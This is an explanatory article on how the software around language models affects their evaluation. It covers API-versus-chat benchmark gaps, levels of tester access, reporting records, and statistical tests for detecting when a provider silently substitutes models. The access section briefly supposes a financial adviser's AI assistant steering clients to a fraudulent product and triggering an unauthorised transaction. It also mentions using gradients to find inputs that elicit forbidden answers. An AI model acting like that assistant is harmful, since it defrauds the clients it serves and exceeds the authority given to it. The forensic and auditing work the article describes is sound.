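# Testing language models through APIs, tools and pipelines as well as chat

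## What lies between a language model and its user

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. The network is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training the network on enormous amounts of writing. Most people use these models through consumer chat products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which add a good deal of other software around the model. Other programs use the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model and receive its replies.

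Many uses of language models are unlike conversation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, mention coding, translation, speech recognition, search, tutoring and reviews of scientific literature. They also expect agents, systems in which a model acts by operating other software, to help with legal and government paperwork. The same model can behave differently in each setting because the software around it differs. Testers therefore need to know what that software does and which parts of it they can access.

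### From probabilities to text

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words.

One worked example starts with the words "So long and thanks for" and assumes a vocabulary of only four tokens. The network gives each token a raw score, or logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It can generate a whole essay by repeating these steps.

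Temperature is a setting that changes how adventurous the random pick is. The software divides every logit by the temperature τ before applying softmax, so that the probability of token i becomes

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where u stands for the logits. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is then exp(difference in logits/τ). "All" leads "the" by 0.3, which makes it about 1.35 times as probable at a temperature of 1 and about 20 times as probable at 0.1. In the four-word example the probability of "all" climbs from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10 it sinks to 0.27, close to the 0.25 that a blind pick among four words would give.

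At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, so the same model given the same text should produce the same continuation. At ordinary settings, a reply is one draw from a distribution, so a tester who asks a question once learns that the model can answer that way, but very little about how often it does.

To turn the network into an assistant, companies train it further on instructions with suitable responses, on pairs of replies where people or another model preferred one, and on problems whose answers a program can check. When someone uses the assistant, the chat software lays out the conversation as a single text, which the model continues. The text begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually never sees. The user's message comes after it, and markers show where each part starts. System prompts can be long. The one for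 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Jurafsky and Martin quote, runs to 1,700 words and covers topics that include the length of bullet points and chemical weapons.

### One question, nine layers

Suppose a customer types into an online shop's help window that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop built its customer-service bot on a language model that it pays a provider to access through an API.

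Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide the path from a question to its answer into nine layers. They made the list to compare ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the same companies' APIs. The list also fits the shop's bot, except that the shop has several controls that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keep for themselves in their own chat products.

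The help window receives the customer's text and may clean it up or reformat it (layer 1). The shop's system identifies the customer and may choose a version of the bot based on their account, such as their subscription tier or whether they are in a trial group for a new feature (2). Software adds the earlier messages in the conversation and perhaps the customer's order history (3). It also adds the system prompt, which might include an instruction to offer a replacement before a refund (4). The request also carries settings such as the temperature and, for models that reason before replying, a limit on the amount of reasoning (5).

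The provider's servers queue the request and process it in a batch with other people's (6). They run it through a snapshot, one dated version of the weights (7). The model may first return a tool call, a structured request for software to do something, in this case to look up the kettle order. The shop's software looks it up and returns the result to the model. A single question can therefore pass through the weights several times (8), so the numbering is not a strict order of events. Finally, filters check the reply, and the help window displays whatever they let through (9).

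| Layer | Who controls it in the shop's bot | What a customer or outside tester can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input handling | The shop | The text as typed, but no changes to it |
| 2. Account and routing | The shop and the provider, each for its own systems | Their own account settings, but no trial groups |
| 3. Conversation and user details | The customer and the shop | The conversation, but not the records that the shop adds |
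| 4. System prompt | The shop; the provider may add instructions | Nothing, unless someone publishes or leaks it |
| 5. Sampling and reasoning settings | The shop, as far as the API allows | Nothing |
| 6. Servers | The provider or a hosting company | Delays and error messages |
| 7. Weights | The provider | At most a model's name |
| 8. Tools | The shop | Sometimes traces, such as a link or an order number |
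| 9. Output filters and display | The shop and the provider | The finished message only |

The shop cannot see the whole system either. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a customer-service chatbot. One organisation supplies the model, another may host it, a developer adds safety rules and company knowledge, and the user's behaviour personalises it. Each party typically sees and controls only the parts it manages. The shop cannot inspect the model's weights, and the provider cannot see the rules in the shop's refund software.

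Wang and colleagues tried to hold constant as many layers as an outsider can. They sent the same plain text to the chat product and the API, opened a fresh browser profile for each trial, used one subscription plan per provider, and switched off personalisation. They disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they began each question with an instruction not to search. They could vary the system prompt, using approximate versions that had circulated publicly, as well as the sampling and reasoning settings. They could not inspect or control the servers or the exact weights, and they could not rule out hidden routing.

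Their table slightly overstates how similar the two routes are by counting input handling and tools as identical. Typing the same text does not guarantee that the same text reaches the model, and a model can ignore an instruction not to search. The researchers themselves state a larger limit, which is that they could not assign the gap to any one layer when the chat products scored lower than the APIs.

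### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Testers describe their access by how far into a system they can reach. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms for these levels of access from security and software testing.

A tester with black-box access can only choose inputs and read outputs. The tester can still ask the bot the kettle question in two hundred wordings and count how many replies promise a refund.

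Grey-box access adds some internal signals, commonly the probabilities of tokens. If the bot must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", the tester can read the probability of "Yes" from a single request, whereas a black-box tester would have to estimate it from many samples. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this gain in accuracy as one reason to grant such access.

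White-box access gives a tester the model's weights and everything the network computes while producing an answer, including its activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. It also gives the tester gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would change the result. A tester can use gradients to search for failures by calculating which changes to a question would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, instead of guessing at wordings.

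Researchers don't fully agree on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training the model further on data the tester chooses) as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, and call access white-box only if testers can also redefine what the training rewards. A report that uses the term "grey-box access" should therefore list what the testers could do.

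The difference is larger in work on investigating accidents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" for a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool calls, but not the weights. In their example, a financial adviser's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match its logs against its stored documents and replay the parts it controls. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with only the harmful outputs has to experiment from outside and will reach a less certain conclusion.

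Casper and colleagues measure how far access reaches into the network (layer 7), while Dehghantanha and Homayoun measure how many of the surrounding layers an investigator holds. Someone can have one kind of access without the other. A person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose maker has published the weights, has white-box access to the model but may know nothing about the shop that uses it. The shop has grey-box access to its bot in the forensic sense, even if its API returns no probabilities.

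*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the specific system under examination and because anyone can easily query an AI system repeatedly. Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is far from enough. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, and a black-box tester cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. If the shop's bot refuses a refund, the refusal may come from the weights, the system prompt or an output filter, and the customer reads the same sentence in all three cases. Both positions can be right. But the 2024 paper also holds that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice, and that is true only of the system the tester actually queried, which in an API test is the API.

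How much access testers have tends to depend on who employs them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) associates white-box access with companies' internal teams, grey-box access with trusted outside auditors, and black-box access with independent researchers and ordinary users. Regulators' access falls between grey-box and white-box.

### Auditing from the outside

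Researchers were testing systems from outside before language models existed. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the responses. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed testing online platforms in a similar way. They cited as a warning SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines used to move its own flights up the list of results until US regulators required such systems to disclose their sorting rules in 1984. Sandvig and colleagues considered disclosure alone insufficient, because expert programmers still disagreed in public about what the published part of Reddit's ranking code did. Besides reading code, they described four ways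 to study a platform in operation: surveying its users, sending it automated queries, running fake accounts ("sock puppets"), and recruiting many people as testers. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a paper also titled *Auditing Algorithms*, continued this study of algorithms "from the outside in", and researchers have since applied the approach to AI search engines and chatbots, including Amazon's customer-service bot. Wang and colleagues place their own work in this tradition. They used software to operate newly created accounts through a browser, a method close to a sock-puppet audit.

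*Caught in the Cascade*, a position paper by Neumann and Singh from April 2025, criticised audits of language models for "missing the middle", because researchers either ran benchmarks on the model or judged the finished application and did not examine the memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and filters in between. In the paper's hypothetical example, someone tells a mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. The memory layer adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, the therapeutic guidelines trigger a protocol for workplace counselling, and the safety filter escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model would show that it can recognise distress, and testing the application would show the counselling it finally offers, but neither test would show how a passing remark became a high-priority case.

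The example is hypothetical, and neither of the pair's two papers measures how often such chains occur or how much harm they do. The 2026 paper also cites much research on single layers, especially system prompts and safety filters, so the complaint is limited to how layers act in combination, including faults that pass between them. To trace the escalation in the mental-health case, an auditor would need the text as it entered and left each layer. For the shop's bot, at least two companies hold those records.

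## Choosing what to test: the model, the API or the finished product

A tester can examine at least three parts of the shop's bot: the provider's model, the endpoint that serves it (one named address on the provider's API) and the help window that customers type into. People tend to call all of them by the model's name. When a company announces that its new model scores 94% on some exam, the score usually comes from testing through an API, but many readers will assume it applies to the app on their phone.

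Each kind of claim needs its own test.

| Claim | What to test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can work out whether a refund is due | The weights, with the prompts and settings that get the best out of them | The weights, or an API whose provider confirms the snapshot |
| This endpoint sorts 95% of refund requests correctly | The endpoint, with the settings that the shop's software will send | An API key |
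| ChatGPT gives shoppers correct advice about refunds | ChatGPT, through its own window and on a stated plan | Ordinary accounts, and permission to automate them |
| The shop's bot pays only the refunds that are due | The whole bot, including the refund software | A test copy of the bot and its logs |
| The system prompt makes the bot refuse refunds | Two copies of the bot that differ only in the system prompt | Control over the system prompt |

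If the bot works out a difficult refund with no help from other software, the model can evidently do it, but a failure may come from another layer, so the model may still be capable of the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), therefore advises testers who want to know what a model can do to adjust the prompts and settings until it performs well. The guide advises those who want to know how useful the model would be in a customer-facing application to copy the prompts, style and difficulty of real use.

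Context validity, a term that Wang, Baumann, Ho and Koyejo (September 2026) adapt from psychology, is the extent to which a measurement made in one setting holds in another. This is separate from whether a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) resembles what people really ask. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had studied context validity earlier, in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini put benchmark and other questions to their own chatbots, and found that personalisation changed the models' behaviour. The larger 2026 study, whose first author is a different Wang, switched personalisation off and measured the remaining difference.

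### The same questions by two routes

Wang and colleagues tested seven systems between 6 March and 24 May 2026: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT; Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. They paired each with the closest identifier on the same company's API.

Six of the nine benchmarks cover general ability: ARC (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), MMLU (academic subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fills a gap in a sentence). Random guessing on WinoGrande therefore scores 50%. The six benchmarks contain 28,659 questions in total, too many to enter repeatedly in a chat window, so the researchers used an existing selection of the 858 most informative.

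They added 200 questions from BBQ, which tests for reliance on social stereotypes, and 200 from AA-Omniscience, which tests expert knowledge. The ninth benchmark, AITA, measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever is asking. It uses 100 pairs of posts based on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Each pair has one post where the forum sided with the writer and another where the story is turned round so that the writer is in the wrong. A system fails the pair if it sides with the writer both times.

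The researchers put every question to every system five times by each route, which produced about 102,000 answers. For each question, the software waited until all the browser and API sessions were ready, then submitted the prompt to all of them within seconds. This made an update partway through the study less likely to affect only one route. The researchers also spread the runs over several accounts: five on ChatGPT Enterprise, three on Claude Pro and three on Google AI Pro. They stripped the formatting from the chat replies and scored the chat and API replies with the same software, which used a small language model to pick out or grade answers. One researcher then checked 1,280 items, mostly ones the software had marked wrong or unreadable, and agreed with it on 98.7% of them.

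Wang and colleagues say in their main account that every question was asked in a new chat, but in an appendix they say the 200 BBQ questions ran one after another with the conversation history intact. They also ran a separate check in which every BBQ question did have its own chat. Claude Haiku scored 83.1% in that check and 84.0% in the main runs, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7% and 93.9%, so leftover history probably made little difference, at least on BBQ.

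### How far the scores moved

All seven systems did better on average through the API, by 1.9 points (Gemini Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The overall gap was 3.4 points.

That average covers 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and the results vary widely. The API did better in 52, the chat product did better in seven, and four were ties. The difference was statistically significant in 42 combinations, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives among them to 5%. The API did better in 40 of those, and the chat product did better in the other two, which were GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag and on BBQ.

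| System and benchmark | API score (%) | Chat score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, AITA | 72.6 | 44.2 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AA-Omniscience | 63.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TruthfulQA | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, BBQ | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Sycophancy accounts for a good part of the overall gap. Excluding AITA lowers the plain average across combinations from 3.4 points to 2.3. Chat products also do not always do worse than APIs. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations, the API behaved worse than the chat product for ChatGPT-4o but better for ChatGPT-5.

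To estimate the overall gap, Wang and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for data in which many results share the same question, benchmark or system. Ordinary averaging would treat five answers to one hard question as five independent pieces of evidence. The mixed-effects model gives each source of variation its own term:

y = β₀ + β₁x + γ₀ⱼ + γ₁ⱼx + uₖ + vₗ + ε

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and x is 1 for the API and 0 for the chat product. β₀ is the baseline chat score, and β₁, the quantity of interest, is the average gap between the API and chat. The term γ₀ⱼ accounts for benchmark j being easier or harder than the rest, and γ₁ⱼ for its gap being wider or narrower than average. The terms uₖ and vₗ account for differences in the general level of system k and the difficulty of question l, and ε is the remaining variation.

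The mixed-effects model gave an estimate of 3.4 points for β₁, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Repeatedly resampling the questions gave 3.2 points, with a much narrower interval from 2.8 to 3.6. The second interval is narrower mainly because the resampling kept the nine benchmarks fixed, so it describes the gap on those nine only. The mixed-effects model treated them as a sample of possible benchmarks, so its interval describes the gap on benchmarks in general, which nine benchmarks are too few to estimate precisely.

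Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend a related method in a report for NIST, the US standards agency, where they applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks. Their method uses odds instead of percentage points. This suits scores near 100% better, because a linear model can predict an impossible score, such as 103%.

### How steady the answers were

A customer who asks the same question twice wants the same answer. Wang and colleagues measured this consistency with test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same item give the same result, right or wrong.

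Suppose a system answers a question correctly in four runs out of five. Five runs make ten pairs. The four correct runs form six pairs that agree, and the incorrect run disagrees with each of the four, so agreement is 60%. Three correct runs out of five give 40%. If the system gets the question wrong every time, agreement is 100%, so high agreement is not evidence of quality.

Overall, agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chat products. Most questions are easy enough for a system to get right every time, so the differences come from the few that remain. If the answers to every unsteady question split four to one, about 8 questions in 100 would be unsteady through the API and about 13 in the chat products. Agreement dropped most for the two ChatGPT systems, with GPT 5.4 Thinking falling from 96.5% to 90.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 98.4% to 97.8%.

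### Trying to make the API behave like the chat product

The choice between testing the API and testing the chat product would matter little if a tester could reproduce the product by changing a few API settings. The system prompt is the obvious place to look for a difference, since the chat product adds one and a bare API request has none. Anthropic confirms on its *System prompts* page that updates to the prompt on its Claude website don't apply to the API.

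The real prompts are hard to get. Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the prompts for its chat products, according to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). Even Anthropic publishes only one version of its core prompt for current models, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Wang and colleagues had approximate prompts for only five of the seven systems.

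With these prompts in place, the API became less consistent, with agreement falling from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat products' 94.8%. The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret because the figures conflict. The researchers report that the average gap, regardless of direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4, but the 45 individual results in their appendix average 3.8 points before and 4.2 after. Whichever pair is right, the prompts did not bring the API's scores on individual benchmarks noticeably closer to the chat product's.

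But the headline figure of 3.4 points does take direction into account, and the system prompts closed most of that gap. Averaged with their signs, the same 45 results put the chat products 3.4 points behind the bare API and only 0.5 points behind the API with a system prompt. The prompts lowered the API's average score by about the right amount, but some individual scores moved too far or in the wrong direction. On AITA, Gemini Fast fell from 85.8% to 55.9%, while its chat product scored 66.8%. Claude Opus rose from 79.2% to 88.0%, although its chat product scored only 68.1%. On HellaSwag, GPT 5.3 Instant fell from 88.3% to 63.0%, although its chat version scored 91.3%. That one result distorts the average, but without it the prompts still reduce the gap from 3.6 points to 1.1. System prompts may well explain more of the average gap than Wang and colleagues allow, and someone with the chat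 products' true prompts could test this.

The researchers also varied the temperature and top-p, which restricts the random pick to the most probable tokens. Neither changed accuracy significantly. Changing the reasoning budget made a significant difference in one of eight tests, where GPT 5.4's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 92.1% at the low setting to 94.4% at the high one.

These tests covered only four models and two benchmarks, BBQ and HellaSwag, with three runs per setting. They left out WinoGrande and AITA, where the gaps were widest. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, the API accepts temperature and top-p only when reasoning is off, so the sampling test could not include the GPT 5.4 Thinking mode that had the largest average gap.

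### How well the result stands up

Wang and colleagues say their central limitation is that the API and the chat product may have been running different weights. The link between the two versions is best documented for GPT 5.3 Instant. The API name used in the study points to the snapshot currently in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Chat* page. If that is accurate, different weights can't explain why GPT 5.3 Instant scored 89.0% on TruthfulQA through the API and 80.3% in the chat product.

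However, the study's single row of results for "GPT 5.3 Instant" probably describes two versions of the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March, after the researchers had run five of the study's nine benchmarks and before they ran the other four in May. The API scored higher than the chat product on all five benchmarks in March, but the chat product scored higher on three of the four in May. The update may not have caused this reversal, since the benchmarks were also different.

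The most dramatic result for ChatGPT, a 19-point gap on WinoGrande with GPT 5.4 Thinking, also deserves some caution. The researchers ran that test on a single day, 8 March, three days after OpenAI launched the model in ChatGPT. The gap also varied a lot between the five runs, with a standard error of 4.9 points, about twice that of any other combination, although the gap is still nearly four times its standard error. Something went badly wrong for the chat product in at least some of those runs, but a repeat a month later might have shown a much smaller gap.

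The chat product may have scored lower because it had less time to reason than the API model. OpenAI periodically adjusts how long its models think in ChatGPT. In January 2026 it cut the thinking time of an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and unintentionally reduced the "Extended" setting too, which it restored on 4 February. The API runs of GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.6% on HellaSwag and 92.8% on BBQ, close to what the researchers got at the high reasoning setting in their separate test. But reasoning time can't fully explain the gap on WinoGrande, because GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning switched off, ten points above the chat product with reasoning on.

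Differences between accounts could also explain the gap between API and chat scores. In a check on BBQ, one ChatGPT account scored 90.7% and two others about 94%. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it was about as large as the average gap between the API and the chat products. Scores varied by no more than about a point among the Claude accounts and among the Gemini accounts.

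The study's rankings are much weaker evidence than its scores. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once through the API and once through the chat product. The rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but 0.07 on GSM8K, where all seven API scores lay between 97.9% and 99.1%. That gap is about three of the 237 questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls such a benchmark saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the high scorers. Any small disturbance will change their order, and two batches of API runs might disagree nearly as much as the API and chat rankings did. Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the change in order comes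 from the chat products.

The paper's most quotable claim is that switching from the API to the chat product can hurt performance as much as "downgrading a full model version". This compares the chat product's average loss for GPT 5.4 Thinking, 5.0 points, with an average difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning off. But the 4.5 is an average of absolute differences. The newer model scored 1.3 points *lower* on average and did worse on eight of the nine benchmarks, so downgrading would have improved most scores. The results show only that the two differences are similar in size, and even this depends on WinoGrande. Without it, the chat product's loss is 3.3 points and the difference between versions is 4.0.

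The main result still holds. Identical questions often got measurably different scores through the API and the chat interface, and the API usually did better. It would take another test to show how large the gap is for another product, or for the same product a month later. The prompts were also unusual for a chat window. Each ARC prompt, for example, contained 25 worked examples before the real question. The study shows that scores can differ when only the route changes, and ordinary conversations differ from API benchmarks in many other ways.

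### What a test report must record

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides the things that can change a score into how the benchmark is set up and how the model is accessed. Reports tend to be more careful about the setup than about the access. For access, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to record the model version, the provider, the inference settings, whether safeguards were on, and the full logs. That list works well for an API, but testers of a chat product need to record more, because the company makes many choices that an API would leave to them.

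| Record | In an API test | In a chat-product test |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Provider or hosting company, and endpoint | Website or app, and subscription plan |
| Model | Exact identifier, and whether it is a dated snapshot or a name that moves | Name in the menu, and any sign of a substitute model |
| Dates | First and last day for each benchmark | The same, plus product updates in between |
| Instructions | Full system prompt and question wording | Question wording, custom instructions, and any published system prompt with its date |
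| Settings | Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and output limit | Thinking level, memory and personalisation |
| Tools and safeguards | Tools supplied, and filters switched on or off | Tools switched off, and the method used |
| Repetition | Runs per question, and whether each began a new conversation | The same, plus the number of accounts and how runs were divided among them |
| Scoring | Method of reading answers, and treatment of refusals and missing answers | The same, plus how the tester extracted text from the page |

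The test date matters most when an API name can point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes a name that always points to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, with a snapshot that OpenAI regularly updates. Two testers who use that name a month apart could test different models. Usage limits can also change which model is tested. Since 18 March 2026, OpenAI has switched some paying users from GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their limit. Testers of agents must also describe the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and controls when it stops.

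With these records, a report could replace the overbroad claim "GPT 5.4 Thinking scores 94% on WinoGrande" with an accurate one: "On 8 March 2026, GPT 5.4 Thinking correctly answered 94.0% of 133 selected WinoGrande questions through OpenAI's API (snapshot gpt-5.4-2026-03-05) and 75.0% in ChatGPT Enterprise with tools and personalisation off. Each figure is the average of five runs."

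## Checking which model an API is serving

Testers usually rely on the provider for the snapshot name they put in a report. The API returns a model name with each reply, but the provider can return the same name even when a different model produced the reply. The shop could test its refund bot in March and be running it on different weights by June without changing its own software.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can save money by answering with a smaller model than the one requested, or with a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to take up less memory. A provider may also send overflow traffic to another version at busy times. A reseller's gateway sells access to several companies' models through one endpoint, and customers can't see where it sends each request. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses "substitution"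 for replacing the model on all requests and "dilution" for replacing it on only some of them.

Researchers noticed early that models behind APIs change. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou benchmarked successive versions of ChatGPT. That took thousands of queries and, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the versions were openly different, so the study could not show whether a single named version stays the same. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The methods below are mostly cheaper, and most of them examine the wording or probabilities of replies instead of counting correct answers.

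### A telltale answer

Suppose an auditor keeps asking an endpoint for a random number between 1 and 100. The advertised model answers "37" 2% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 60% of the time. If the provider diverts 10% of requests to the substitute, the overall rate becomes

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%

In 300 requests the auditor should see "37" about 23 times instead of 6.

Because these counts vary by chance, an auditor who raises an alarm at 11 or more would wrongly accuse an honest provider in about 4% of audits (the false-alarm rate) and would catch the diversion in more than 99% (the power). If the provider diverts only 1% of requests, the expected count is just under 8, and the auditor would catch it about one time in six using the same threshold.

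Auditors rarely know such a telltale answer in advance, because they don't know which substitute to expect. Most methods therefore look for any difference at all.

### Comparing two samples of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a reference that the auditor trusts, such as published weights. To look for drift, the auditor can use the API's own earlier replies as the reference. The test then measures how far apart the two sets are, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

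MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the reference P, and z and z′ are two from the API Q. E stands for an average, and k measures how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues' preferred k counts the positions at which both replies have the same token. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result differs from zero only by chance.

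For example, suppose a prompt asks for a coin flip, and the reference returns "heads" 80% of the time while the API returns it 50% of the time. Two reference replies match 68% of the time, two API replies match 50% of the time, and a reference reply matches an API reply 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To see whether chance could produce a value this large, the auditor can randomly reassign the replies to the two sets many times and recompute the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

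With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). An audit cost less than $1. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed more than an entirely different model would have.

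Dilution greatly weakens this test because the MMD is a squared distance. If the provider in the coin example diverts only 10% of requests, the API returns "heads" 77% of the time and the MMD falls a hundredfold, from 0.18 to 0.0018. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of replies from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model, power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Even without dilution, they found power below 20% against quantised copies of three smaller models. This conflicts with the strong results Gao and colleagues report for 8-bit copies in a similar set-up.

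### Watching the probability of one token

Some APIs give grey-box access to the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the software draws from. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because servers batch requests together and use different hardware, so the researchers average them over two batches of requests and compute

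S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in each batch and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling the requests between batches again shows whether S is larger than chance would allow.

They tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They scored each method by the probability that a changed model gets a higher S than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878 and the MMD test 0.670. Tracking could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the MMD test could do so only when half the weights were removed. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the MMD test.

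The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although a company can change its chat product without changing its API. Their alarm required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations, so few of the 37 are likely to be chance. Their causes are much less clear. Of the four providers the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Either new weights or a software upgrade can set off the alarm, and one of the 37 was probably only a change in how the software labels tokens.

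The method compares the endpoint with its own past, so a provider that used a substitute model from the first day would also pass. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned log probabilities.

### Allowing for honest differences

Two honest providers can serve the same weights and still produce different text. One may use a higher temperature, while the other penalizes repeated words or adds a default system prompt. Providers seldom document these choices.

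Suppose the auditor who counts "37"s is testing an honest provider whose system prompt raises the rate from 2% to 5%. With a threshold of 11, the auditor would wrongly accuse this provider in almost nine audits out of ten. Raising the threshold to 22 brings false alarms back to about 5%, but it lowers the chance of catching a 10% diversion from over 99% to about 65%. Any test that allows for every honest configuration involves some version of this trade-off.

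Mei, Tian and colleagues (October 2026), in *API-TAIL*, reduce the cost of that allowance. Their test needs a local copy of the advertised weights, so it works only for open-weight models, but it asks the API for nothing except text. The auditor runs each returned reply through the local copy and computes

z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where T is a temperature and the sums run over the tokens in the reply. The surprisal sₜ is minus the log probability of token t, so it is large for an unexpected token. Hₜ is the average surprisal the model would produce at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. A typical reply has a z near zero, and a reply above 3 contains a lot that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.

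The auditor then picks the temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. If a substitute model writes one reply in ten, those replies still stand out. The auditor counts the replies with z scores above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates 16 to 19 honest configurations on the local copy, finds the count that each exceeds in at most 5% of audits, and takes the largest. In the main tests the threshold was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

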